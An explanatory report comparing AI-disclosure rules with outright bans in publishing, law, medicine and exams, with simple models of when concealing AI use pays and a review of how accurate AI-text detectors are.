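# Disclosure requirements versus outright bans for AI use in high-stakes work

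## What do disclosure rules and bans require, and what are they for?

Generative AI, chiefly the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes fluent text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journals, courts, health systems and exam boards have had to decide how people may use such tools in work that others depend on. The two main approaches are disclosure rules and bans. A *disclosure rule* lets people use AI for all or part of a task if they state that they did. A *ban* forbids using AI for a task, even if the person discloses it. Under both, a person remains responsible for the work. Other arrangements fall between these two or outside them.

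Asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and provide two sources that support its point is a small act, but the rules can treat it very differently.

- A journal author may do this at Springer Nature. Under the publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, she should declare the copy editing, and she must make sure that both sources are real and relevant.
- A barrister in England has no general duty to mention it. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), which comes from the profession's regulator, rates minor text edits as low risk and legal research as medium risk. The barrister must be open about AI if the client or the court asks, and answers for any mistake in the sources.
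- A doctor in California may put the paragraph in a message about a patient's results. The State of California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that AI generates, but, as Inside Privacy's *California enacts health AI bill and protections for neural data* explains, the duty falls away once a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.
- A student doing coursework for a UK exam board must name the tool and the date, keep a copy of the questions and answers, and explain the use. These are the terms of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) (JCQ is the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the boards). Wording that the chatbot supplied earns no marks. In a written exam the student may not do it at all.

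### Five regimes

Bans are the simplest rules to state. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned LLM use in part of its 2026 peer review. Reviewers under its Policy A may not use LLMs at any stage, though the conference excuses inadvertent use through web search and spelling checkers. Its Policy B is a *limited permission*, which allows some uses and forbids others but doesn't require reviewers to disclose any of them. Policy B reviewers may ask an LLM to explain background concepts, find related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask it to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors.

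Journals usually require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the January 2025 policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. They found that 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 27 prohibited it, 2 allowed it without a declaration, and 1,529 had no policy on it. Authors publishing in those 1,529 journals still have general duties. For example, inventing data is misconduct whether or not they use AI.

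A *certification rule* requires a person to vouch for the accuracy of the work, however it was produced. The Civil Justice Council (2026), in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed something close to this for lawyers' pleadings and written arguments in England and Wales. The Council, an advisory body, saw no need for a further rule about AI if the document bears the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Legal Futures (2026), in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, reported that the Council kept this position in its final report that October.

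Actual rules often combine bans, declarations and certificates. In New South Wales, a single Supreme Court practice note forbids using AI to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, and requires each one to state that nobody did so. The note allows AI for written submissions, but an author who has used it must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

Bans came first. In January 2023 The Verge reported that schools, colleges and the programming site Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT, while Springer Nature allowed such tools but required openness about their use. Booth reported in *Exam boards publish AI guidance for schools* that top universities were banning AI in coursework and exams that spring. Publishers have since moved towards disclosure, and He and Bu counted nearly 800 more journals with disclosure rules in October 2025 than in January.

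### The four parts of a rule

Every rule has four parts: the use that triggers it, the statement it requires, how compliance is checked, and the consequence of a breach. Most of the difficulty in drafting comes from the trigger. The Civil Justice Council wanted to leave out what it called administrative uses, meaning spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and formatting. Its working group then disagreed about legal research software. It also warned that AI is becoming so embedded in legal tools that it may soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used it. The final report ties the duty to the result, so the test for a witness statement is whether AI has "generated or influenced its substantive content".

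Springer Nature sorts AI uses by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) rates language polishing green and extensive copy editing amber, but does not define the boundary between them. Using an LLM to generate core research reasoning is red if the author does not disclose it. An earlier version of the publisher's policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy editing from declaration, so an author who learned the old rule can break the new one in good faith. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), an interview-style account of freelance work, reports that many "No AI" policies went on to list acceptable uses, and that this contradiction encouraged secrecy. The paper proposes a "disclosure ladder", on which the duty to report grows with the importance of what the AI did.

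Disclosure rules also differ in what the person must say and where. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose that on its first page, and the judge may then ask which parts. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers to identify the exact portions, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation is accurate. Most journals want the statement in the methods or acknowledgements, where any reader can find it, but a few want it in the cover letter or submission system, where only the editors will see it. News readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) pointed out that short notices leave out things they would want, such as a contact for reporting errors, and that people may skip long ones as they skip cookie banners. The Civil Justice Council worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility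 from the lawyer to the software, and its final report rejected a general duty to name it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

Some checks are much stronger than others. Anyone with a law library can look up a citation. Establishing whether a student wrote a paragraph is much harder, and JCQ relies mainly on teachers who know the student's usual work. *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), from England's exams regulator Ofqual, accepts detection software as one source of evidence but never as the sole basis for a finding, partly because of the risk of a *false positive*, human work wrongly judged to be AI-made. A check can also break another rule. Springer Nature warns its reviewers that some AI detectors keep uploads and train on them, so running an unpublished manuscript through one would breach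 confidentiality.

As a penalty, ICML may reject a reviewer's own submissions to the conference. JCQ's sanctions go up to disqualification and being barred from qualifications for several years. English courts can admonish a lawyer publicly, impose costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to the regulator or the police, or begin contempt proceedings. The courts can use these powers when false material is put before them, whatever its origin, whereas ICML can punish a reviewer for using an AI tool even if the review is excellent.

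### What the rules are for

That last difference exists because rules about AI serve at least five purposes, and rules that suit one purpose can be useless for another.

If the aim is an accurate product, certification fits best. A disclosure statement does not make a citation true, and a judge who relies on an invented case, as has happened, gains little from learning which program invented it. Disclosure does suggest where to look for errors. The Civil Justice Council saw that benefit in requiring a declaration from litigants without lawyers, but noted that they might ignore the requirement. But people also misstate the law without AI, and a duty to vouch for every citation catches those errors too. The weakness of certification is that a lawyer can sign without checking.

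Even an accurate text can defeat the purpose of an exam grade or a witness statement. A grade is meant to show what the student can do, and a witness statement is meant to record what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words. Ofqual is concerned about students submitting material that does not reflect their own knowledge, skills or understanding. That concern favours a ban, and preferably *supervised assessment*, meaning an exam or interview under observation, where staff can prevent outside help. Disclosure is less useful here because it only tells the examiner which parts deserve no credit. Bans also have drawbacks. Ofqual points out that removing internet access may stop students from showing the full range of research skills being assessed, and in some qualifications using AI is itself one of the skills tested.

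Confidentiality depends on where the text goes. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot has already shared it with a third party, and declaring the AI use later can't undo that. A rule to protect confidentiality therefore has to govern which tools people use, which makes limited permission the natural approach. ICML's Policy B allows only LLM tools that do not train on users' logged data and limit how long they keep it. The Bar Standards Board treats AI use as outsourcing, so barristers must make sure that the supplier can protect their clients' information.

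Consent requires notice to the person affected, ideally beforehand, which favours a rule requiring disclosure to patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes two such laws. The EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever clinicians use AI in the patient's care. The review itself favours notice in proportion to how much the AI matters to the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* takes a similar position and suggests that routine grammar editing of text a clinician has approved may need no individual notice.

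In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to want notice at the point of care, while physicians feared that it would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. One bioinformatician imagined a doctor on call in the middle of the night, and asked whether the doctor should have to disclose looking something up, or whether not looking would be the greater risk to the patient. The same example counts against bans in medicine, because a ban would withhold the tool from patients it could have helped. ICML builds consent into its review assignments. Authors say whether reviewers may use LLMs on their paper, and the conference sends papers that require Policy A only to reviewers who are bound by it.

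Some institutions mainly want to learn how people use AI so that they can write better rules. People presumably answer most freely when they risk nothing by answering, which favours either a survey with no special rule or a declaration without consequences. ICML surveyed its community in November 2025 before drafting the two policies. It also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random so that it could compare their scores. A ban makes it harder to learn how people use AI, because anyone who declares using it admits to breaking the rule.

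A single disclosure can serve conflicting purposes. JCQ wants students to acknowledge AI use so that teachers can judge whether it was appropriate, but students lose marks because of that same acknowledgement.

### Compliance, and how to count hidden use

Those lost marks are a *disclosure penalty*, the loss of trust, marks or standing that follows an honest statement of AI use. A rule has a *chilling effect* when it discourages uses that it permits. The freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* repeatedly feared punishment for minor or permissible uses. *Hidden use* is AI use that breaks a ban or goes undisclosed where a rule requires disclosure. The English barrister who tidies a paragraph with AI and doesn't mention it is not engaged in hidden use, because no rule requires disclosure.

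The *compliance rate* is the share of people covered by a rule who do what it requires, and it is easy to misread. If a disclosure rule covers 1,000 authors, and 200 use AI but only 10 of them disclose it, the compliance rate is 81%, because the 800 who don't use AI have nothing to declare and count as compliant. Among the authors who use AI, the rate is 5%. This second rate is usually the more interesting one, but calculating it requires knowing how many authors use AI, which nobody can observe directly.

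Surveys are one way to estimate that number. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. Self-reports miss people who are afraid to admit using AI, and probably those who don't realize that their word processor or search engine now contains an LLM. The 20% also counts everyone who reported using AI, whether or not they told the court.

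Text statistics can estimate AI use without relying on authors to report it honestly. He and Bu used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the share of AI-written text that makes the wording of a large batch of papers most probable. The estimate applies to the whole batch and cannot show whether a particular author used AI. Formulaic technical prose and the habits of non-native English writers can inflate it, and it does not separate polishing, which most journals allow, from wholesale generation. It also misses any use that doesn't affect the wording, such as asking an AI tool for two sources. He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 in early 2025. That looks like a rough order of magnitude at best, because it divides an estimated proportion of AI content by a share of papers, and they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements.

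The number of people caught using AI secretly depends on the *detection rate*, the chance that someone discovers a given hidden use. If *H* is the number of hidden uses and *d* is the detection rate, the expected number of true catches is *d* × *H*. Twenty catches could mean 40 hidden uses at a detection rate of 50%, or 400 at 5%, and any false positives inflate the count. Caught cases also over-represent careless users. In the American case *Kohls v Ellison*, an expert's use of AI to draft his report became notorious because the report contained misinformation. An expert who had checked every reference first would probably not have been caught.

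## When does a rule make hiding AI use worthwhile?

A careful user who is unlikely to be caught has less reason to admit using AI. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on the risk of being caught, the consequences, and how well she could do honestly. Under a ban, her only honest option is to work without AI, while a disclosure rule also lets her use AI and report it. A small model shows how much difference this makes.

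### A threshold model

Suppose a worker has a report to write. If she writes it without AI, the job is worth *a* to her, counting the pay, the hours it takes and what her manager thinks of her. If she uses AI and discloses it, the job is worth *d*. If she uses AI and hides it, the job is worth *h* as long as nobody finds out. If *q* is the chance that she is caught and *L* is what she would then lose in penalties and reputation, hiding is worth *h* − *qL* on average.

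Under a ban, admitting AI use only invites the penalty, so her real choice is between abstaining and hiding. She abstains if *a* is larger than *h* − *qL*, which is the same as

*q* > (*h* − *a*) / *L*.

Under a disclosure rule she compares hiding with the better of her two honest options, so she is honest if

*q* > (*h* − the larger of *a* and *d*) / *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 20, *d* = 30, *h* = 60 and *L* = 80. The ban deters hidden use if the detection rate is above (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5, while the disclosure rule needs a rate above only (60 − 30)/80 = 0.375. If stigma cuts the value of disclosing from 30 to 15, abstaining becomes her better honest option and the disclosure rule's threshold rises to 0.5. She then never discloses, whatever the detection rate, so the disclosure rule has the same effect as a ban.

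| Detection rate | Average value of hiding | Ban | Disclosure rule, *d* = 30 | Disclosure rule with stigma, *d* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | hides | hides | hides |
| 0.4 | 28 | hides | discloses | hides |
| 0.6 | 12 | abstains | discloses | abstains |

The larger of *a* and *d* is always at least *a*, so in this model a disclosure rule never needs more enforcement than a ban, and it needs less whenever the worker would rather disclose than abstain.

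At a detection rate of 0.4 she uses AI under either rule, but her readers learn of it only under the disclosure rule. At 0.6 only the ban stops her from using it, which favours the ban if the use is itself the harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives the example of competitive chess, where computer assistance counts as doping because the game exists to evaluate the players. The same applies to exams. A journal that mainly wants accurate papers has less reason to take on the extra enforcement, and under a ban it loses any improvements the AI would have made.

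If nobody checks or nobody punishes, *qL* is zero and the worker discloses only if *d* is at least as large as *h*. The same paper argues that voluntary norms fail for this reason. The drawbacks of disclosing fall on the author while the benefits go to science as a whole, so the paper calls for mandatory, verifiable disclosure.

Economists use the same algebra for other kinds of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to a company in India deciding whether to comply with data-protection law. Complying costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). Being sanctioned for a breach would cost 350 crore in fines and reputational damage, so compliance pays once the chance of being sanctioned exceeds about 3%. The worker's threshold under the ban is 50% because her gain from hiding is half as large as her potential loss.

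An institution that can't catch more people can punish those it catches more severely. Doubling *L* to 160 halves both thresholds, but it also makes false positives more harmful. If checkers wrongly accuse 5% of people who don't use AI, abstaining is worth *a* − 0.05*L*, and the ban's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Someone who has already disclosed has little to fear from a detector, so the disclosure threshold stays at 0.375.

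### The payoffs move

Better AI raises *h*. If *h* goes from 60 to 80 and nothing else changes, the ban needs a detection rate of 0.75 and the disclosure rule needs 0.625. Once *h* passes 100, the ban fails even if checkers find every hidden use, because the work is worth the punishment. The disclosure rule may hold up better, since better AI should make openly AI-assisted work more valuable too. If *d* rises by 20 along with *h*, the disclosure threshold stays at 0.375. The disclosure threshold therefore depends mostly on the disclosure penalty, while the ban's threshold rises as AI becomes more useful.

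AI may also make evasion easier. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm. When the firm can use AI too, the regulator has to invest more before its monitoring deters anything. Too small an investment can produce more flagged cases than human reviewers can handle.

Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, tested whether analysts in a consulting firm benefit from hiding AI use. Two junior analysts wrote four research briefs without AI and then revised them with ChatGPT. The researchers told 43 managers how each brief was made and left another 49 to guess. Those who had to guess couldn't tell the two kinds apart and rated the ChatGPT versions higher. Those who were told credited the analysts with fewer hours for the ChatGPT versions. An analyst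 in that firm would do best to use ChatGPT without disclosing it, which the paper calls "shadow adoption". Some of the higher rating may come from the extra round of work, though, since every ChatGPT version began as a finished brief.

The same experiment suggests that avoiding AI isn't safe either. Managers who had to guess suspected AI in 73% of the briefs written without it. Of the managers told that a brief involved no AI, 44% still thought it did. If this suspicion lowers *a* by 10 points, the ban's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

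Some experimental evidence suggests that, because of stigma, openness about AI use can discourage it much as a ban would. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to categorize images using AI recommendations, with a possible contract extension based on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed it less often and performed worse. They couldn't hide their AI use, so some of them gave up useful help.

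How much silence protects an author also depends on what readers already suspect. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, modelled a team of *n* authors that has used AI. Staying silent costs each author *b*, which could be a bad conscience or the expectations of the journal. Disclosing brings stigma *s*, but readers don't know which author used the tool, so each bears only a share. Readers also think there is a probability *r* that a silent paper used AI. Disclosing pays if

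*b* > (*s*/*n*)(1 − *r*).

With illustrative values of *s* = 40 and *r* = 0.25, a solo author discloses only if *b* is above 30, while a member of a four-person team discloses if *b* is above 7.5. Fourie's data on economics working papers don't support the model's prediction that larger teams disclose more. Solo papers disclosed AI use more often than team papers, and among papers by the same economist, team size made no detectable difference. Fourie suggests one possible reason: if every coauthor has to agree, a larger team has more people who might object. The role of *r* is still plausible, because staying silent hides nothing if readers assume that everyone uses AI.

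Labels can also encourage people to hide AI use by making unlabelled work more valuable. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a digital art platform that first required artists to disclose AI use and later added automatic detection based on file metadata. The disclosure requirement deterred evasion at first. After detection began, evasion rebounded as artists adapted to its predictable rules, and unlabelled works drew more engagement and sales. The study compares behaviour before and after each policy change, so other events around those dates could explain part of the pattern. If its explanation is right, deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and a predictable check can lower that estimate.

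Many universities choose not to use AI-text detectors, which keeps the detection rate low. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 university policy documents, of which 4 prohibit AI by default and 24 permit it with limits. Of the 23 that address detectors, 16 avoid or ban them and only one requires them. Avoiding detectors is defensible given the risk of false positives, but it means that a default ban on AI in unsupervised work relies almost entirely on people's honesty.

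### Abstainers, concealers and disclosers

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model for platforms such as YouTube, where creators have to label some AI-made content. Human-made content has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to make. AI cuts the cost to *δc*, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, and gives quality *v*, which can be above or below 1. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of its quality. Some audiences care about authenticity more than others, so *f* varies between creators, evenly from 0 to 1. The platform detects AI content with probability *β*. If it catches unlabelled AI content, viewers discount it by a further factor *k* and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. A creator's payoffs are:

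- human-made content: 1 − *r* − *c*
- hidden AI: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*
- disclosed AI: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*

These correspond to *a*, *h* − *qL* and *d* in the simple model, except that the loss from discovery now depends on the creator's audience. Creators can therefore split into three groups. Those with the least accepting audiences avoid AI because they would lose too much if discovered, those with the most accepting audiences disclose because a label does them little harm, and those in the middle conceal.

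The paper illustrates its results with *β* = 0.6, *k* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5. If AI also halves the cost of production and makes content 1.5 times as good, the paper's formulas give a best penalty for the platform of about 0.31, at which 32% of creators abstain, 21% conceal and 47% disclose. A penalty of about 0.44 would end concealment but raise the share who abstain to 43%. The platform earns more from the better AI content, so it tolerates some concealment.

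Wu and colleagues describe three regions as AI quality rises. With the settings above, the first lasts until AI content is 1.3 times as good as human work. Creators in this region either abstain from AI or disclose it, and the platform sets a penalty high enough to prevent concealment where it would otherwise tempt them. In the second region, up to about 1.9 times, some creators abstain, some disclose and some conceal, and the penalty is intermediate. Beyond that, nobody makes content without AI, and the best penalty is zero because punishing concealment would only reduce the value of good content. When AI cuts costs a lot, the platform skips the middle stage and drops the penalty straight to zero.

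In the model, the platform does better with the disclosure rule than with detection software alone only when AI's quality and its cost saving are both intermediate. Under detection alone, creators have no duty to label and face no penalty. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages creators from using it. If it is very good, the rule attaches a discount to the best work. In the worked example, the platform would earn about 2% more without the rule. The rule cuts the share of content that is AI-made and unlabelled from 38% to 9%, but it also cuts the share of creators who use AI from 95% to 68%. Across the whole model, disclosure always increases transparency, but it improves the average quality of content only if AI work is worse than human work.

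Creators as a group always lose from the disclosure rule. Human-made content earns the same with or without the rule. Hidden AI content earns no more than before, because discovery now brings a penalty and a loss of trust. Viewers always discount disclosed AI content, whereas under detection alone some of it would go undetected and would not be discounted.

These results don't transfer directly to courts or exams. "Optimal" here means best for a platform that takes a share of revenue, and an exam board earns nothing from a better AI-written essay. The model also assumes that creators whose human work is wrongly flagged can clear their names at no cost, which few accused students can do. The model doesn't include a ban, but removing the option to disclose roughly approximates one. In the worked example, the 47% who would have disclosed then conceal their AI use if the penalty stays the same.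 But if the platform also takes down the AI content it catches, concealing pays less than human work for every creator, and the ban works. So whether a ban backfires can depend on whether people who are caught keep the benefit of using AI.

### Do bans reward concealment?

The case against bans is that they leave no permitted way to use AI, which removes the reason to disclose it. The freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. They often took a prohibition as a reason to stay silent, though the clients who wrote the prohibitions expected to be told about any violation.

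People who gain the most from AI have the most reason to break a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose companies disallowed generative AI. Some admitted using it secretly, and three described using it on a personal laptop. One described a choice between using it "behind the scenes" to keep the job and working more slowly without it. For such a person *a* is low, so the ban's threshold is high. Concealment also improves with practice. Knowledge workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) saw hiding the obvious signs of AI as a valuable skill, partly because it reaffirmed their own expertise.

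Surveys show that hidden AI use is common, but they give less evidence on whether bans cause it. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The gap suggests that people also hide uses that no policy forbids. Shame alone may lead people to hide their use. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Chicago survey whose researchers suspect that students understated their AI use because they didn't want their peers to think them incapable or dishonest.

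One reply from defenders of bans is that the thresholds above describe a single worker, while a rule covers many people with different temptations. If *a* = 20, *d* = 30 and *L* = 80 as before, the detection rate is 0.4, and *h* is spread evenly between 30 and 80, then everyone uses AI under the disclosure rule and 36% hide it. Under the ban, 56% use AI, all of them secretly. The ban therefore produces more hidden use but much less use overall, which could be a good tradeoff for an exam board but is probably a bad one for a journal.

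Another reply is that most people don't calculate like this but follow rules out of duty or habit. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which the control group was supposed to work without an AI assistant. The researchers estimated that 13% of the group used AI anyway, based on signs such as emojis, pasted chatbot text and sudden jumps in word count. A careful cheat could have escaped that check, and a study participant probably has less at stake than a student or a job applicant, but 13% is still low for such a weakly enforced rule. Workers also limit their AI use without being told to. Those interviewed for *The Fabricated Front* (2026) often did so where a personal voice or the origin of the work mattered, even if the output was good enough.

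The model can account for a sense of duty by subtracting *m*, the discomfort of breaking a rule, which makes hiding worth *h* − *qL* − *m*. With *m* = 20, the ban's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the disclosure rule's from 0.375 to 0.125. With *m* above 40, hiding isn't worthwhile under the ban even without checks.

Clarity matters here because *m* may be larger for a ban. A student who uses a chatbot when the rule is "no AI" knows that she is cheating, while an author who has to declare "substantial" AI assistance can persuade himself that his use wasn't substantial. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how honest scholars might do this. They might forget the AI's part in early drafts, compare themselves with someone who accepted everything the chatbot wrote, or use a vague phrase that satisfies the rule but tells the reader almost nothing.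 Loi expects the pressure to be strongest on the most important work, based on incentives rather than data.

If breaking the ban causes a discomfort of 25 and falsifying the declaration causes only 5, the threshold is about 0.19 for the ban and about 0.31 for the disclosure rule, so the ban is easier to enforce. This happens whenever the difference in discomfort is larger than *d* − *a*, which is 10 here.

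Real bans are probably not that much clearer. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, freelancers read actual client policies and said what they thought was allowed. Their answers varied widely for nearly every kind of policy except explicit prohibitions, which supports the case for bans. But they still thought "no AI" policies allowed more than the clients intended, though the gap was about half as large as for policies allowing AI for minor tasks. Contradictions within policies caused some of the misreading. The freelancers planned to follow the policies as they understood them, so at least some of the rule-breaking in this market may come from misunderstanding, which a higher penalty would do little to fix.

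Duty is also weaker in some people than in others. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in their writing, cites research on UK business students in which moral disengagement, the habit of excusing one's own conduct, predicted AI misconduct. The link was stronger among students who found AI useful, used it habitually or were good at prompting it. Those students have the highest *h*, so a ban that relies on conscience is probably least effective on the people it most needs to restrain.

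## Can forbidden or undeclared AI use be detected?

If the people who gain most from AI are the least restrained by conscience, a rule has to rely on the chance of catching them. By late 2026, the best detectors could almost always distinguish text written entirely by AI from text written entirely by a person. They did much worse when AI reworded a person's text, and many rules depend on identifying that case. Someone who uses AI only to test an argument may leave no trace in the text.

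### Estimates for a group

He and Bu estimate AI use in journals from words that LLMs use more often than human authors do. Their estimate describes a batch of papers, not any one author.

Suppose a word appears in 5% of the abstracts that people write and 15% of those that AI writes. If it appears in 7% of a journal's 10,000 abstracts, about 20% of them are AI-written, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. The word then appears in 700 abstracts, 300 by AI and 400 by people. An editor who accused all 700 authors would be wrong more often than right, and would miss 1,700 of the 2,000 AI abstracts. The 20% estimate can still be accurate, because chance variation averages out over thousands of abstracts. Real estimates combine many words, but even they can't establish whether a particular abstract is AI-written.

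Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a different measure in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They compared each peer review with 45 AI-generated reviews of the same paper. On average, similarity rose steadily with the AI's share of the work, but many human reviews that an AI had only polished scored the same as fully AI-written ones. A classifier trained on these scores wrongly marked 2% to 4% of purely human reviews as AI.

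Researchers can also estimate AI use across a group by adding up a detector's verdicts on individual documents. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this to compare ICML's two reviewing policies. Some wrong verdicts are acceptable in that comparison if they are about equally common in both groups, but not in a misconduct case against one reviewer.

### How a classifier judges one document

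A document classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero train their classifiers on large collections of human writing paired with AI versions of it. Many open-source detectors instead measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since AI tends to choose likely words.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 models a text and a simple prompt asking who wrote it, and the best ones matched the specialist detectors. Models can also identify anonymous human writers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from ICML 2020.

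A score of "98% AI" on a student's essay is easy to misread as the probability that the student broke a rule. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists several things the score might mean: the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written.

Raising the threshold protects innocent writers but lets more AI text through. Each company also scales its scores differently, so the same threshold means different things in different products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) therefore suggests that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, say 0.5%. It can then set each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. In the paper's tests, Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' text even with a cap of 0.01%. GPTZero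 and a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%.

### What the newest tests found

To measure false positives, researchers need texts they know people wrote, so most use writing from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas matched 1,992 such passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, with AI versions. Saha and colleagues generated peer reviews with several LLMs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors. It ran one test against plain AI text and another against AI text that sounded less like a chatbot's usual prose.

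Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rewrite scientific abstracts for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, as did Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram Labs, combined 24 existing datasets.

| Test | AI text | Pangram: human text flagged | Pangram: AI text missed | GPTZero: human text flagged | GPTZero: AI text missed |
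|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | everyday genres | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Saha and colleagues | fully AI peer reviews | 0% | 1.7% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Epoch AI | plain passages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI | harder passages | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues | rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 44% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | rewritten abstracts from 2009–18 | 0.02% | 6.5–79.8% | – | – |
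| Desai and colleagues | fully AI text, many genres | 0% | 3% | – | – |

Both detectors rarely mislabeled human writing as AI in these tests. Originality.ai did worse in Epoch AI's test, with 4% false positives, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai is biased towards labeling text as AI.

A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* human texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). That upper limit is 0.03% for the 9,687 human documents that Desai and colleagues used, 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495, and 1.5% for the 200 on which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Detector companies may also have trained on some of these old texts, which would make the detectors look more accurate than they are.

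The miss rates vary much more. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts that GPT-5 rewrote and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The detectors they trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, so a detector that works well on one model can miss nearly all the text from a newer one. Running a separate detector for each LLM doesn't solve this, because the false positives add up. When they combined 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the set wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.

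Pangram has since replaced the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. Desai and colleagues report 97% for its successor, but that figure applies to text that AI wrote from scratch. Rewritten scientific text is harder to detect. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) lists short texts and essays that people and AI write together as other weak points for detectors.

People can also disguise AI text to avoid detection, and test results differ on how often this works. Karr and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of AI texts were still flagged after someone had tried to disguise them, while in Saha and colleagues' test Pangram still labelled 93% of disguised AI reviews as AI or mixed. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), from the University of Florida, concludes that commercial detectors are unreliable, easy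 to evade and poorly suited to judging academic misconduct. That seems right about evasion, at least by a determined user, but the low false positive rates on fully human writing suggest that it is too harsh as a general verdict.

### Writers in a second language

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they are biased against people who write English as a second language. It comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, described in *Who Wrote This?*. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL English test as AI-generated, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector.

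Later tests suggest that the risk of false positives depends on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers wrote before ChatGPT. Four that rely on simple word-probability statistics flagged practically every manuscript, while one called Binoculars flagged almost none. Corrections by human editors raised one detector's false positive rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and cut another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study has no native-speaker comparison group, so it can't directly measure bias against non-native writers, but it shows that some detectors can't distinguish this kind of writing from AI text.

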